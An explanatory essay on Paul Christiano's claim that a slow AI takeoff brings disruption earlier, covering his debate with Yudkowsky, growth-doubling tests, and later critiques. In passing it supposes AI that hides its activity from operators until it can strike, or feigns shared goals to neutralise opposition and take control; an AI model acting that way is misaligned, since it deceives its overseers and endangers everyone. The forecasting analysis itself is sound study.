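# Paul Christiano's claim that a slow AI takeoff brings disruption earlier

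## What did Christiano claim, and earlier than what?

In February 2018 Paul Christiano published the essay "Takeoff speeds" on his blog. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. He was then at OpenAI and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. "Takeoff speeds" is about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Christiano argued that people who expect a slow takeoff expect AI to change the world more, and sooner, than people who expect a fast one do.

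Christiano was joining a ten-year-old argument. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a short history. Hanson expected AI to arrive the way farming and industry did, through many inventions by many people over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built a human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own abilities would carry it to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) within a few hours to a few years. In this scenario, one group would make the breakthrough while the rest of the world still thought such AI was decades away. That group, or its AI, would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to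 overpower everyone else.

Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, but he agreed with Yudkowsky that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next, was very likely. They disagreed about the years before superintelligence. Christiano believed that AI slightly weaker than AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do) would already have transformed the economy. He reasoned that a somewhat worse version of a very useful thing is easier to build and still very useful. As he understood them, believers in a fast takeoff thought weaker systems would matter little compared with AGI.

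Christiano described the difference between slow and fast takeoff in terms of economic growth. World output, the total value of goods and services produced in a year, grows by about 3% a year. In a fast takeoff, he wrote, growth goes from 3% a year to 3000% without stopping at 30%. At 3000%, output multiplies by 31 in a year, doubling every ten or eleven weeks. At 30%, it doubles in a little over two and a half years. Christiano expected the world to spend some time at rates like 30%. He guessed that merely very powerful AI might bring growth of 50% a year, and that growth would take years, rather than months or decades, to rise from there to 100%.

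Yudkowsky did not think the 3000% figure described his view. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which he responds to Christiano's essay passage by passage and then debates him, he said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. In that scenario, people would never record a year of 3000% growth.

### The definition in numbers

Christiano also offered a test: a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. He added that a slow takeoff should also have an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on.

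An economy that doubles in *n* years grows each year by a factor of 2 to the power 1/*n*. A doubling in eight years therefore means growth of about 9% a year, in four years 19%, in two years 41%, and in one year 100%. At 3%, output takes about 23 years to double. Two invented paths, each starting from an output of 100, show how the test sorts them:

| Year | Path A: growth | Path A: output | Path B: growth | Path B: output |
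|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 15% | 133 | 5% | 111 |
| 4 | 20% | 159 | 10% | 123 |
| 5 | 25% | 199 | 100% | 245 |
| 6 | 35% | 269 | | |
| 7 | 50% | 403 | | |
| 8 | 100% | 807 | | |

Path A is a slow takeoff because output grows 15 to 35% a year in years 3 through 6, multiplying by 2.3 over those four years, before the first one-year doubling starts in year 8. Path B is a fast takeoff because output multiplies by only 1.2 in the four years before the jump.

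The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. If the two could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which a growing economy doubled would fall within a four-year period in which it also doubled.

A single year of 30% growth is also not enough for a slow takeoff. Three years at 3% followed by one at 30% multiply output by only 1.4, short of the required doubling, so a jump to 3000% in the fifth year would still make the takeoff fast. Smooth acceleration can fail the test too. If growth is 3, 6, 15, 40 and 100% in successive years, output doubles in the fifth year, but the first four years multiply it by less than 1.8. The test depends on how long the world spends at intermediate growth rates, and continuous progress can pass through them too quickly to meet it.

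Despite his complaints about the essay, Yudkowsky was willing to disagree with Christiano on this test. He said that if an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling, he would happily argue that no four-year doubling will come before it.

History offers a rough check on how unusual a fast takeoff would be. For AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), researchers took estimates of world output reaching back into prehistory. They asked whether each doubling in *n* years had followed an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. They found two apparent exceptions:

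- Between 4000 and 3000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC it doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling in as few as 24,000. Just before this period output had taken some 15,000 years to grow by a third of what a doubling required, so a full doubling at that pace would have needed about 45,000 years.

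The 300 years after 1300 AD came close to being a third exception, but an earlier doubling rules them out, and part of that growth followed two centuries of decline. The Industrial Revolution is not an exception, because on these figures output passed through the intermediate growth rates first.

The pattern Christiano predicts has held for about five thousand years, which gives him some support. The data are thinnest around the exceptions, so AI Impacts calls the older one less clear. That exception also coincides with the beginning of agriculture, so anyone who thinks AGI will be a change on that scale can read the record as a precedent for a fast takeoff.

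### Sooner than what?

Christiano's phrase "more impact, sooner" needs a reference date. If AGI arrives in the same year whether takeoff is gradual or sudden, the phrase is correct, because the gradual takeoff will have changed the world more at every moment before then. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a later Astral Codex Ten post, shows this by overlaying graphs of the two, with the gradual line higher everywhere.

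Yudkowsky called the phrasing disingenuous. He objected that the two sides don't share a fixed date for when superintelligence comes within reach, because that date depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales. People who expect slow takeoffs usually expect AI's large effects to be further in the future. He said the honest graph has the slow line starting to rise shortly before the fast line peaks, then climbing gently to its own peak later.

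The rows below use invented dates to show the difference. In both, the gradual path brings large effects eight years before AGI, and the sudden path brings them at the same time as AGI.

| | Sudden: large effects | Sudden: AGI | Gradual: large effects | Gradual: AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides agree on the date of AGI | 2040 | 2040 | 2032 | 2040 |
| Each side uses its own date | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2045 |

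In the first row, the believer in slow takeoff expects upheaval eight years sooner than the opponent does, and in the second row, seven years later. Yudkowsky was right about how the two camps' forecast dates tended to compare. But his objection doesn't refute Christiano's sentence if it is read as a claim about order, that upheaval comes before AGI. Christiano could not properly say that a person who comes to believe in slow takeoff should therefore expect disruption at an earlier date.

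### Takeoff speed and the date of AGI

One argument partly restores the calendar claim. In this literature, *timelines* are forecasts of when AGI or something like it will arrive. According to *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a gradual takeoff implies shorter timelines if the difficulty of building AGI is held fixed. Useful early systems speed up AI research, attract money, talent and computing power, and free workers from other jobs to work on AI. In a sudden takeoff, none of this help arrives until the end.

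Suppose AGI takes 20 units of research, where a unit is what researchers achieve in a year without AI's help. On the sudden path, they need 20 years. On a gradual path, they might work for ten years at the normal rate, three at double speed and one at four times the normal speed, completing the same 20 units in 14 years.

Tom Davidson of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy built a much more detailed model on the same principle. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he reported that counting the work of pre-AGI systems shortens timelines. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* notes that an earlier model, which left this work out, predicted human-level AI in about 2052, while Davidson's predicted it in 2043. The two models also differ in other ways, so the nine-year gap is only a rough indication of the size of the effect.

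Readers of the LessWrong post raised several objections to the general claim. One was that early profits would add nothing if investors in a world with a sudden takeoff were already spending as much as the field could usefully absorb. Another reader thought the claim was close to trivial because it amounts to saying that faster growth before takeoff brings takeoff sooner.

The most instructive reply changed what the comparison holds fixed. Suppose that AI halfway to AGI is due in 20 years on both paths. On the sudden path, AGI follows at once, in year 20. On the gradual path, the second half takes another ten years, so AGI would arrive in year 30. If feedback from useful early systems brings the halfway point forward by ten years and AGI by five, AGI arrives in year 25, still later than on the sudden path. The conclusion therefore depends on whether one starts from an agreed distance to AGI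 or from an agreed view of how far AI has already come. People arguing about AI mostly agree on how far it has come, because they can see the same systems, but disagree about how much further there is to go.

Forecasters have therefore drawn opposite conclusions from the same link. Suppose AGI brings the first one-year doubling in 2029. A slow takeoff would then require a complete four-year doubling by the end of 2028, with growth averaging 19% a year from the start of 2025. Someone confident in slow takeoff infers from an ordinary economy that AGI must be further off. Someone with separate reasons to expect AGI by 2030 infers from the same economy that takeoff will be fast. Slow takeoff, AGI by 2030 and an economy that has not yet accelerated cannot all occur together, so both inferences are valid, and growth figures alone are not enough to choose between them.

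A reader of the LessWrong post took Christiano's "and so on" to mean that no doubling can take less than a quarter as long as the one before. The reader started from the latest doubling of US output, which took 23 years, from 1998 to 2021. The next three doublings could then take as little as 5.75 years, 1.4 years and about four months, or seven and a half years in all. A slow takeoff can therefore be over within a decade, but it would still include several years of extraordinary growth as a warning.

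Some people instead think that an early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely, as *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues. One worry behind this is a "compute overhang", computing power that developers could use for training but have not yet used. A ban on large training runs, for instance, would let this unused power build up, and AI could then leap ahead when the ban ended. A person could accept this argument about causes and still treat AGI being near as evidence that takeoff will be fast.

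### A misleading name

Much of the confusion comes from the word "slow". Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used it for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, with "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff can take a few years, which makes it moderate on Bostrom's scale. Davidson measured takeoff from when AI can readily automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks to when it can automate all of them. Assuming AGI by 2100, he gave about a 50% chance that this would take less than three years and a 25% chance that it would take less than one.

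The forum writer Raemon objected to the term at length in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff meant one that took more calendar time, and feared that policymakers would assume the same and relax. The post proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. One reader answered that "fast" had always suggested the steepness of the curve, in which case the old words work well enough. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a gradual takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

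### Why the order of events matters

Christiano cared about the speed of takeoff because it affects plans for AGI. If takeoff is slow, anyone trying to steer the arrival of AGI will be working in a world where, as he put it, "crazy stuff is already happening". He thought many of his colleagues were planning for a world that looked like 2018 plus one exceptional laboratory.

The clearest case is the difficulty of getting ahead of competitors. Christiano suggested that in a world moving that quickly, getting a year ahead of everyone else would be as hard as developing aeroplanes thirty years early. The comparison is reasonable because output that doubles every year grows as much in one year as it would in 23 years at 3%, and every competitor is working with tools from the same boom. Under those conditions, a plan that relies on one careful group reaching AGI well before its rivals looks much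 weaker.

According to another forum post, *takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* on AI risk, partly because they change who does which research. If takeoff is fast, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, and the people already worried about it will do most of the alignment research. If takeoff is slow, weaker systems will misbehave in visible and expensive ways first. Companies will then assign many people to those failures, and the worried minority should look for problems that industry will neglect. The post's author admits to misreading colleagues' proposals for years by overlooking this. Some techniques had seemed like inventions, such as using current AI systems to help evaluate new ones, but came to look like forecasts of what companies would do anyway.

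People often treat a slow takeoff as the safer case because it also gives governments time to react and lets researchers test systems just below human level. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that it is safer on balance, but that the advantage is not clear-cut, since large economic, technological and probably social changes would already be under way when the real danger arrived. With many companies and states competing, no single actor would be in a position to do everything right.

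Christiano had written that by the time of incredibly powerful AI, everyone would probably already be "freaking out". Yudkowsky doubted this, and replied in September 2021 by comparing it to the way people were freaking out about Covid. He said the US drug regulator was still working slowly, and rich countries, having secured most of their own vaccines, were not rushing to build more factories. People were alarmed in their own way, but politicians were not even discussing the measures he thought obvious. He suspected Christiano of imagining a population that behaves like effective altruists, the movement to which much of the essay's audience belonged.

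He said he was commenting on the habits of thought in the essay, not on takeoff speed as such. His point doesn't contradict the growth prediction, because output could double in four years even if governments respond late and badly. But it does weaken any plan that relies on alarm to produce good policy. People who expect a slow takeoff have more reason than most to worry about this, because they predict several years in which those governments will be in charge.

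## Why would weaker AI transform the world before AGI arrives?

Christiano argues that developers will build a slightly worse AI before they build an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If he is right about both, radical change will begin before the most capable systems exist. He thought this pattern had held up very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He considered the conclusion probable, giving a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

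Yudkowsky accepts the first premise, but only in a sense that he thinks makes it useless. A precursor nearly always exists, he argues, but it may do almost nothing. For example, the first nuclear reactor, at the University of Chicago, was almost critical an hour before it was critical. Earlier experiments with nuclear systems had produced little net power.

In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky called the second premise "a massively invalid reasoning step". An AI might contain 19 of the 20 insights behind a later one and still have much less than 95% of its ability. And 95% of the ability need not produce 95% of the effect. For example, an AI that can hide only 95% of its activity from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide all of it before striking. Yudkowsky also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's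 market value.

Whether the two premises hold depends on whether "slightly worse" refers to technology or usefulness. If it refers to technology, the first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is open to Yudkowsky's objection. If it refers to usefulness, the second premise is nearly true by definition, but developers might never build a system only slightly less useful than AGI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the difference with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A third-tier journal publishes a paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and the same rate of progress transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

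A single possible counterexample shows that Christiano's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, and Yudkowsky said he offered his scenarios for that purpose. To show that Christiano is probably wrong, Yudkowsky also has to show that AGI will resemble the counterexamples more than it resembles ordinary technology.

### Humans and chimpanzees

His favourite counterexample is chimpanzees, which he says have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10% of the human effect on the world. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees with little change in that effect, then roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans, who went on to build spaceships.

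*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also converts the comparison between chimpanzees and humans to AI's timescale. Seven million years separate the two, out of some 500 million since the Cambrian period. The same share of AI's history, counted from the 1950s, is about one year. A chimp-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so a one-year step from there to human level would be a fast takeoff.

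Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or invention, so a simple change could make them much better at both. AI developers do select for usefulness, and will adopt any easy change that increases it. The same post compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When the chief executive opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected profit for so long.

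Yudkowsky agreed that selecting for general ability should change the curve somewhat. But brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be able to build nuclear power plants. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so some small change to a chimp-like design must bring a very wide range of abilities. AI developers could come across a similar change.

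A week later, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to work out how small the difference between chimpanzees and humans was in a second conversation, joined by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Christiano guessed that the difference was mostly brain size, or more of the changes already under way among primates. Extrapolating from the effect of brain size among people, he put chimpanzees about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky asked why elephants, whose brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, are not more intelligent, and why large dinosaurs never developed human-like intelligence. He concluded that hominids had better neural algorithms. Cotra pointed out that this was evidence of an innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, which could have come long before chimpanzees. Yudkowsky conceded that his model did not require a major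 innovation after chimpanzees in the same way, though he still expected that many smaller changes had occurred.

The chimp case weakens Christiano's argument by showing that a jump in impact is possible, but it doesn't defeat the argument, because AI developers could discover things in a different order than evolution did. They might build narrower systems that transform the economy before they find a design as general as the human one. Yudkowsky thought this would take a strange coincidence, in which developers miss the general design for years while finding something else good enough to double world output. Christiano expected general ability to appear early, in systems still weaker than people, because designers would accept slower and more expensive systems to get it. Yudkowsky called that very plausible, but saw no reason why such a system, given a hundred times more computing power,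 should need years to become dangerous.

### A missing insight

AGI might depend on one insight, a "secret sauce" without which nothing works very well. Christiano doubted this and asked for historical examples. Yudkowsky's list included:

- the atomic bomb
- the Wright brothers' aircraft
- AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the best human Go players
- AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins

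He added elsewhere that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

Go programs had improved by about one stone, the game's unit of handicap, each year since 1980. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's best program was five or six years ahead of that trend, then recalculated using Elo ratings, which are based on results between players. The program was rated about 3,200 points above the best one of 2012. At the earlier pace of 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years and agreed that this was much more than his first estimate.

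Christiano attributed the jump in Go to a lack of earlier investment. Individuals and small groups had written Go programs until a large laboratory took up the problem, so large gains were still available. He expects few such gains to remain once many people are spending heavily on a technology. The Wright brothers' aircraft also came from a field with few workers, and it needed years of improvement before it mattered much. By then, aviation was becoming an industry. Christiano thought Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of 2021. Yudkowsky also cited the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, but Christiano estimated that its advantage over a well-tuned version of an older design was only about threefold.

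Christiano conceded that a jump like nuclear weapons was at the outer limit of what seemed plausible for AI, and said that equally strong arguments for a jump in AI would largely persuade him. But he noted that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. With a few more years and tens of billions more, he said, the bomb would have been a significant but not absurd improvement in destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky had remarked earlier in the conversation that some graph could surely make even nuclear weapons look like business as usual, especially one that measured destruction against the whole industry's spending.

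Yudkowsky's broader complaint was that Christiano's essay assumes a world with no valuable secrets about AGI, using "secret" in the investor Peter Thiel's sense of something people could find out but few have. In such a world, everyone knows which path leads to AGI, and everyone who could profit from it is already investing, so nobody can spend $1 billion on the right path before someone else has spent $100 million. He compared this to a world that had mRNA vaccine factories ready before Covid appeared. He thought that in the real world, companies could spend a trillion dollars on AI while the decisive prototype came from a neglected part of the field.

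Christiano's argument allows for secrets, as long as they are rare where many people are looking. He also said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if research spending leapt from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky allowed that AGI might lie in the middle of the gold rush, but objected to treating this as the default. The possibility of a missing insight therefore makes a slow takeoff less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it matters less as more people search more of the field.

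### Self-improvement as a chain reaction

Christiano responded to the idea of runaway self-improvement by arguing that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work so smoothly. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation. The table starts with 1,000 neutrons and compares two factors that differ by only 0.2%.

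| Generations | Neutrons at a factor of 0.999 | Neutrons at a factor of 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 905 | 1,105 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 22 million |

A chain reaction with a multiplication factor just below 1 dies out, while one just above 1 grows for as long as there is fuel. Two nearly identical designs can therefore have completely different results, as Yudkowsky said. But just above the threshold, each generation adds little growth. The number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double at a factor of 1.001, and 70 at 1.01. Doubling is still quick in a reactor because a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. For AI, the speed depends on how long each round of improvement takes and how fast the factor rises, and the analogy gives neither number.

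Yudkowsky guessed that mediocre self-improvement would come a month, or possibly an hour, before great self-improvement. Christiano's argument for slow takeoff needs a gap of years, but his statement gives only the order of the two events. Yudkowsky's objection therefore defeats the argument unless Christiano can say something about the length of the gap.

### When AI overtakes human researchers

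Christiano argued for that interval in Yudkowsky and Christiano. Suppose human researchers double the usefulness of AI systems every year. AI starts out improving AI far more slowly than the researchers do, then gradually speeds up. It overtakes them when it is about as fast as they are, so the first doubling driven by AI also takes about a year. The improved AI then works faster, so the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Christiano saw no reason why AI should overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds.

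In the second conversation, Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need to "foom", a nickname for explosive self-improvement, without human help would halve every year. Both men agreed that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. They disagreed about whether it would come more than two years earlier, which would let it finish before the faster AI arrived. On Christiano's guess it would come about 13 years earlier, since two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, or about 13 halvings.

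Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what happens when the time to foom (runaway AI self-improvement) first becomes finite. Yudkowsky expected it to be short from the start, while Christiano expected it to start long and then shrink. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

Yudkowsky was not sure that "as fast as the humans" meant anything. He asked what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would be, and when in prehistory hominid intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. Christiano proposed measuring the computing power needed for a fixed task. For one standard image recognition test, that amount had been halving in a little over a year. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to measure but not obviously relevant.

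The crossover argument works if AI's ability to do AI research rises steadily through the human level. Christiano admitted that if AI improved at research the way it had improved at Go, the change would be extremely fast. He also expected a sudden takeoff if people spent a long time unwilling or unable to use AI in research and then started using it.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it supports a weaker conclusion than Christiano's claim about world output. When each doubling takes half as long as the last, the whole series (12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on) adds up to two years. A slow takeoff requires output to double over a complete four-year period first, so much of that growth would have to come from AI that had not yet overtaken human researchers. Christiano and colleagues discussed the alternative, in which earlier systems have no physical effect on the economy and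 AI software improves explosively before anything else changes. He considered this unlikely but coherent. How likely it is depends partly on regulation, how slowly businesses adopt AI, and how much research companies automate internally.

### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano argued that a developer was unlikely to skip the intermediate stage by paying for a far larger training run than anyone had tried. If someone could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half that sum six months earlier to train one that merely transformed the world, because its owners would have had six months of absurd profits. The same reasoning applies to military power, since a rival could have bought a large advantage earlier, for less, and used it to seize what the leader had.

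Yudkowsky said that evolution could produce *Homo erectus* before it could produce a human. Half the training brings roughly half the benefit only if technology, ability and the outside world contain no thresholds, which is the point in dispute. He added that the argument assumes developers can control the most powerful system they can build. If they can't, sensible developers will hold it back instead of selling its services.

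He also doubted that investors would see the opportunity in time. World markets fell in September 2021 over the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, which he had already been reading about for weeks, and those markets have far more participants than the AI industry. Christiano noted that the fall was 1.5% between Friday and Tuesday, after a drift of 2.5% over the previous two weeks. The episode is weak evidence either way.

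A more serious problem is that each halving covers only six months. Covering four years would take eight halvings in a row, so a system costing 1/256 of the final sum would already have to be speeding up the whole economy. The argument therefore still depends on Christiano's second premise, that much cheaper systems can have very large effects. The investment argument gives a good reason to think that people will build such systems if they are possible, but it can't show that they are possible.

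### Does the danger depend on a sudden jump?

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and it calls for a worldwide halt. Critics of the book soon returned to the question of whether AI progress would be continuous.

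Clara Collier argued in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, that the book's argument depends on a radical discontinuity but barely defends one. Fast takeoff gets two sentences in the introduction. She thought the book's claim that humanity gets only one real test made sense only if today's systems can teach researchers nothing about superintelligence. She noted that AI progress had been fast but had followed fairly predictable scaling laws, the regular relationships between training resources and performance. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier observed that it had already spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of the review by denying that his arguments depend on fast takeoff.

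*Contra Collier on IABIED* defends Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. It argues that the book's fictional AI can't improve itself much because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that the danger doesn't require much self-improvement. It adds that even gradual progress leaves only one chance at the final step, just as people with plenty of spacecraft experience might have only one chance to deflect an asteroid. Continuous progress can also be very fast, as in *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters that extends a predictable trend and still reaches an intelligence explosion.

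If that defence is right, the book can be right about the daneven if Christiano is right about the order of events. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2021, when he imagined an AI that persuades voters to accept open borders and more housing, doubling world output in four years before AGI arrives. He said everyone would still die. Collier later dropped the claim that the book relies on an intelligence explosion, but still argued that its story needs a sharp break between the dangerous AI and earlier ones.

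*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* includes many related complaints from other reviewers. The philosopher Will MacAskill said the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when huge amounts of AI labour could help align the next generation of AIs. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, took Yudkowsky to mean that a crucial change comes when AIs become able to take over, however gradually their abilities grow. The post also quotes Christiano, who agrees that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but thinks they can learn from earlier experiments and failures.

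In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill's best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates. He gave a much larger explosion a 10–20% chance. The book's defenders had said that present alignment work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be confident even that it is insufficient, when researchers may have systems close to AGI to help them and might gain extra time by keeping those systems under control.

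## Could AI become very powerful before the economy shows it?

AI could improve smoothly all the way to superintelligence, and Christiano's growth prediction could still fail. He measures takeoff by world output, which AI raises only when people use it on a large scale.

Yudkowsky expects law and institutional inertia to keep growth near its usual trend until AI ends the world. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, he argued that a shortage of cleverness no longer holds back most of the economy. Designing a vaccine takes a day, he said, but getting permission to sell it takes years, and regulation accounts for most of the cost of aeroplanes and medical technology. Rich countries could greatly increase output by opening their borders and building houses, but they forbid both, and he expected them to forbid AIs from building houses too. A company with a world-ending AI might also know how to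 make a true self-driving car, but he expected the world to end a few years before regulators would have approved it.

Christiano saw room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some places might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that rich countries already make the same regulatory mistakes almost without exception. Christiano also pointed out that AI could transform output even if most people didn't adopt it. Google was already about 1% of the US economy, and he imagined it and its peers growing to 10 or 20%.

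A few permissive countries would help Christiano's case, but they would have to grow very fast to meet the test. A country that produces a fifth of world output would have to grow by 53% a year to double world output in four years if the rest of the world grew at 3% a year.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found little to bet on in their debate. Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to suddenly produce a hugely profitable AI, even if someone could suddenly produce one that ended the world. Modest AI profits would therefore not count against Yudkowsky's view.

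### Human output plus AI output

Growth could also come too late to pass Christiano's test even if regulators don't delay it. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes AI as a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest but has little effect on total output until it is nearly large enough to dominate. Christiano answered with a simple model in which total output is human output plus AI output.

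Hold human output at 1, call AI output *a*, and let AI output multiply by *g* each year. Total output will double over the coming year when

1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

Christiano worked through the case in which AI output triples every year. If human output is fixed at 1, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output also reaches 1, for a total of 2. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and the total was 1.01, so the economy grew by a factor of 1.98 over those four years, just short of the doubling that a slow takeoff requires. Christiano counted this case as slow because human output would have been growing as well. If human output grows by 3% a year, the economy grows by a factor of 2.19 in the four years before the first one-year doubling starts.

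If AI output instead multiplies by ten every year, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is only 0.125. The economy has grown about 12% in the previous four years, so this is clearly a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew smoothly.

The model assumes that AI output grows at a constant rate and, more importantly, that AI and human work are perfect substitutes. In reality the two often make each other more useful, which economists call complementarity. When they do, AI raises output while it is still a small part of the economy. For example, if total output were (1 + √*a*)², AI work equal to 1% of human work (*a* = 0.01) would raise output by 21% instead of 1%. The table shows how much total output grows in the four years before the first one-year doubling.

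| AI work multiplies each year by | Perfect substitutes | Strong complementarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.85 times | 6.21 times |
| 3 | 1.98 times | 4.05 times |
| 5 | 1.33 times | 2.17 times |
| 10 | 1.12 times | 1.52 times |

Assuming a generous amount of complementarity, a fivefold annual increase leads to a slow takeoff instead of a fast one, but a tenfold increase still leads to a fast takeoff. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that AI's difficulty with long tasks would by itself create enough complementarity for an unambiguously slow takeoff. Another participant in the discussion thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, but agreed that a slow takeoff would be likely if this was wrong.

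Christiano expected other things to slow AI down. AI research needs computers and large experiments as well as labour, so doubling the labour would not double the results. Companies would also find it harder to multiply their investment once they were spending hundreds of billions of dollars. But most AI systems might work on AI research, which employs very few people. AI progress would then start to accelerate when AI could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions.

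After weighing this, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40 and 50%. Almost all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary between slow and fast, and he gave less than 10% to a sudden leap of the kind Yudkowsky describes. He had therefore become less confident that progress would pass his own test for a slow takeoff, though more confident that it would be continuous.

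### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks world output is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come when a dangerous AI is deployed, when its training ends, or years before either.

Better AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but the two might require different abilities and take different amounts of time to happen once AI had those abilities. Companies might need years to spread a new technology through the world economy. An AI that was only pretending to share its developers' goals would have less to do, since it would only need to neutralise its opposition. It could therefore take control before growth accelerated, even if people had invented the technologies that would accelerate growth several years earlier.

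Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850, so anyone relying on output to detect Europe's growing dominance would have noticed it far too late.

He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, which has an obvious weakness. The conquests were highly visible to the conquered people, so a late rise in output doesn't mean the world was calm beforehand. This supports Christiano's broader claim that AGI will arrive in a world where strange things are already happening, but it weakens the case for his choice of measure.

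World output can also understate the size of a technological change. Suppose AI makes half of a $100 basket of goods ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the other half. The basket now costs $55. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs about $50. Those goods are a thousand times cheaper in the second case than in the first, but the same money buys only 10% more baskets.

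Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether there are warning shots, whether people recognise the risk, how varied the AI systems are, how many actors hold power, and how strange the world has become. These conditions are more relevant to planning than a doubling of output, but much harder to measure. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. He thought companies would develop AI products quickly enough to deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions existed.

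### What AI can do and what it has changed

Tom Davidson's work on takeoff speeds distinguishes a "capabilities takeoff", a rise in what AI can do, from an "impact takeoff", a rise in what it has changed. Christiano's test combines the two. Davidson counts a task as one that AI can "readily" do if automating it would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation, even if nobody has automated it yet.

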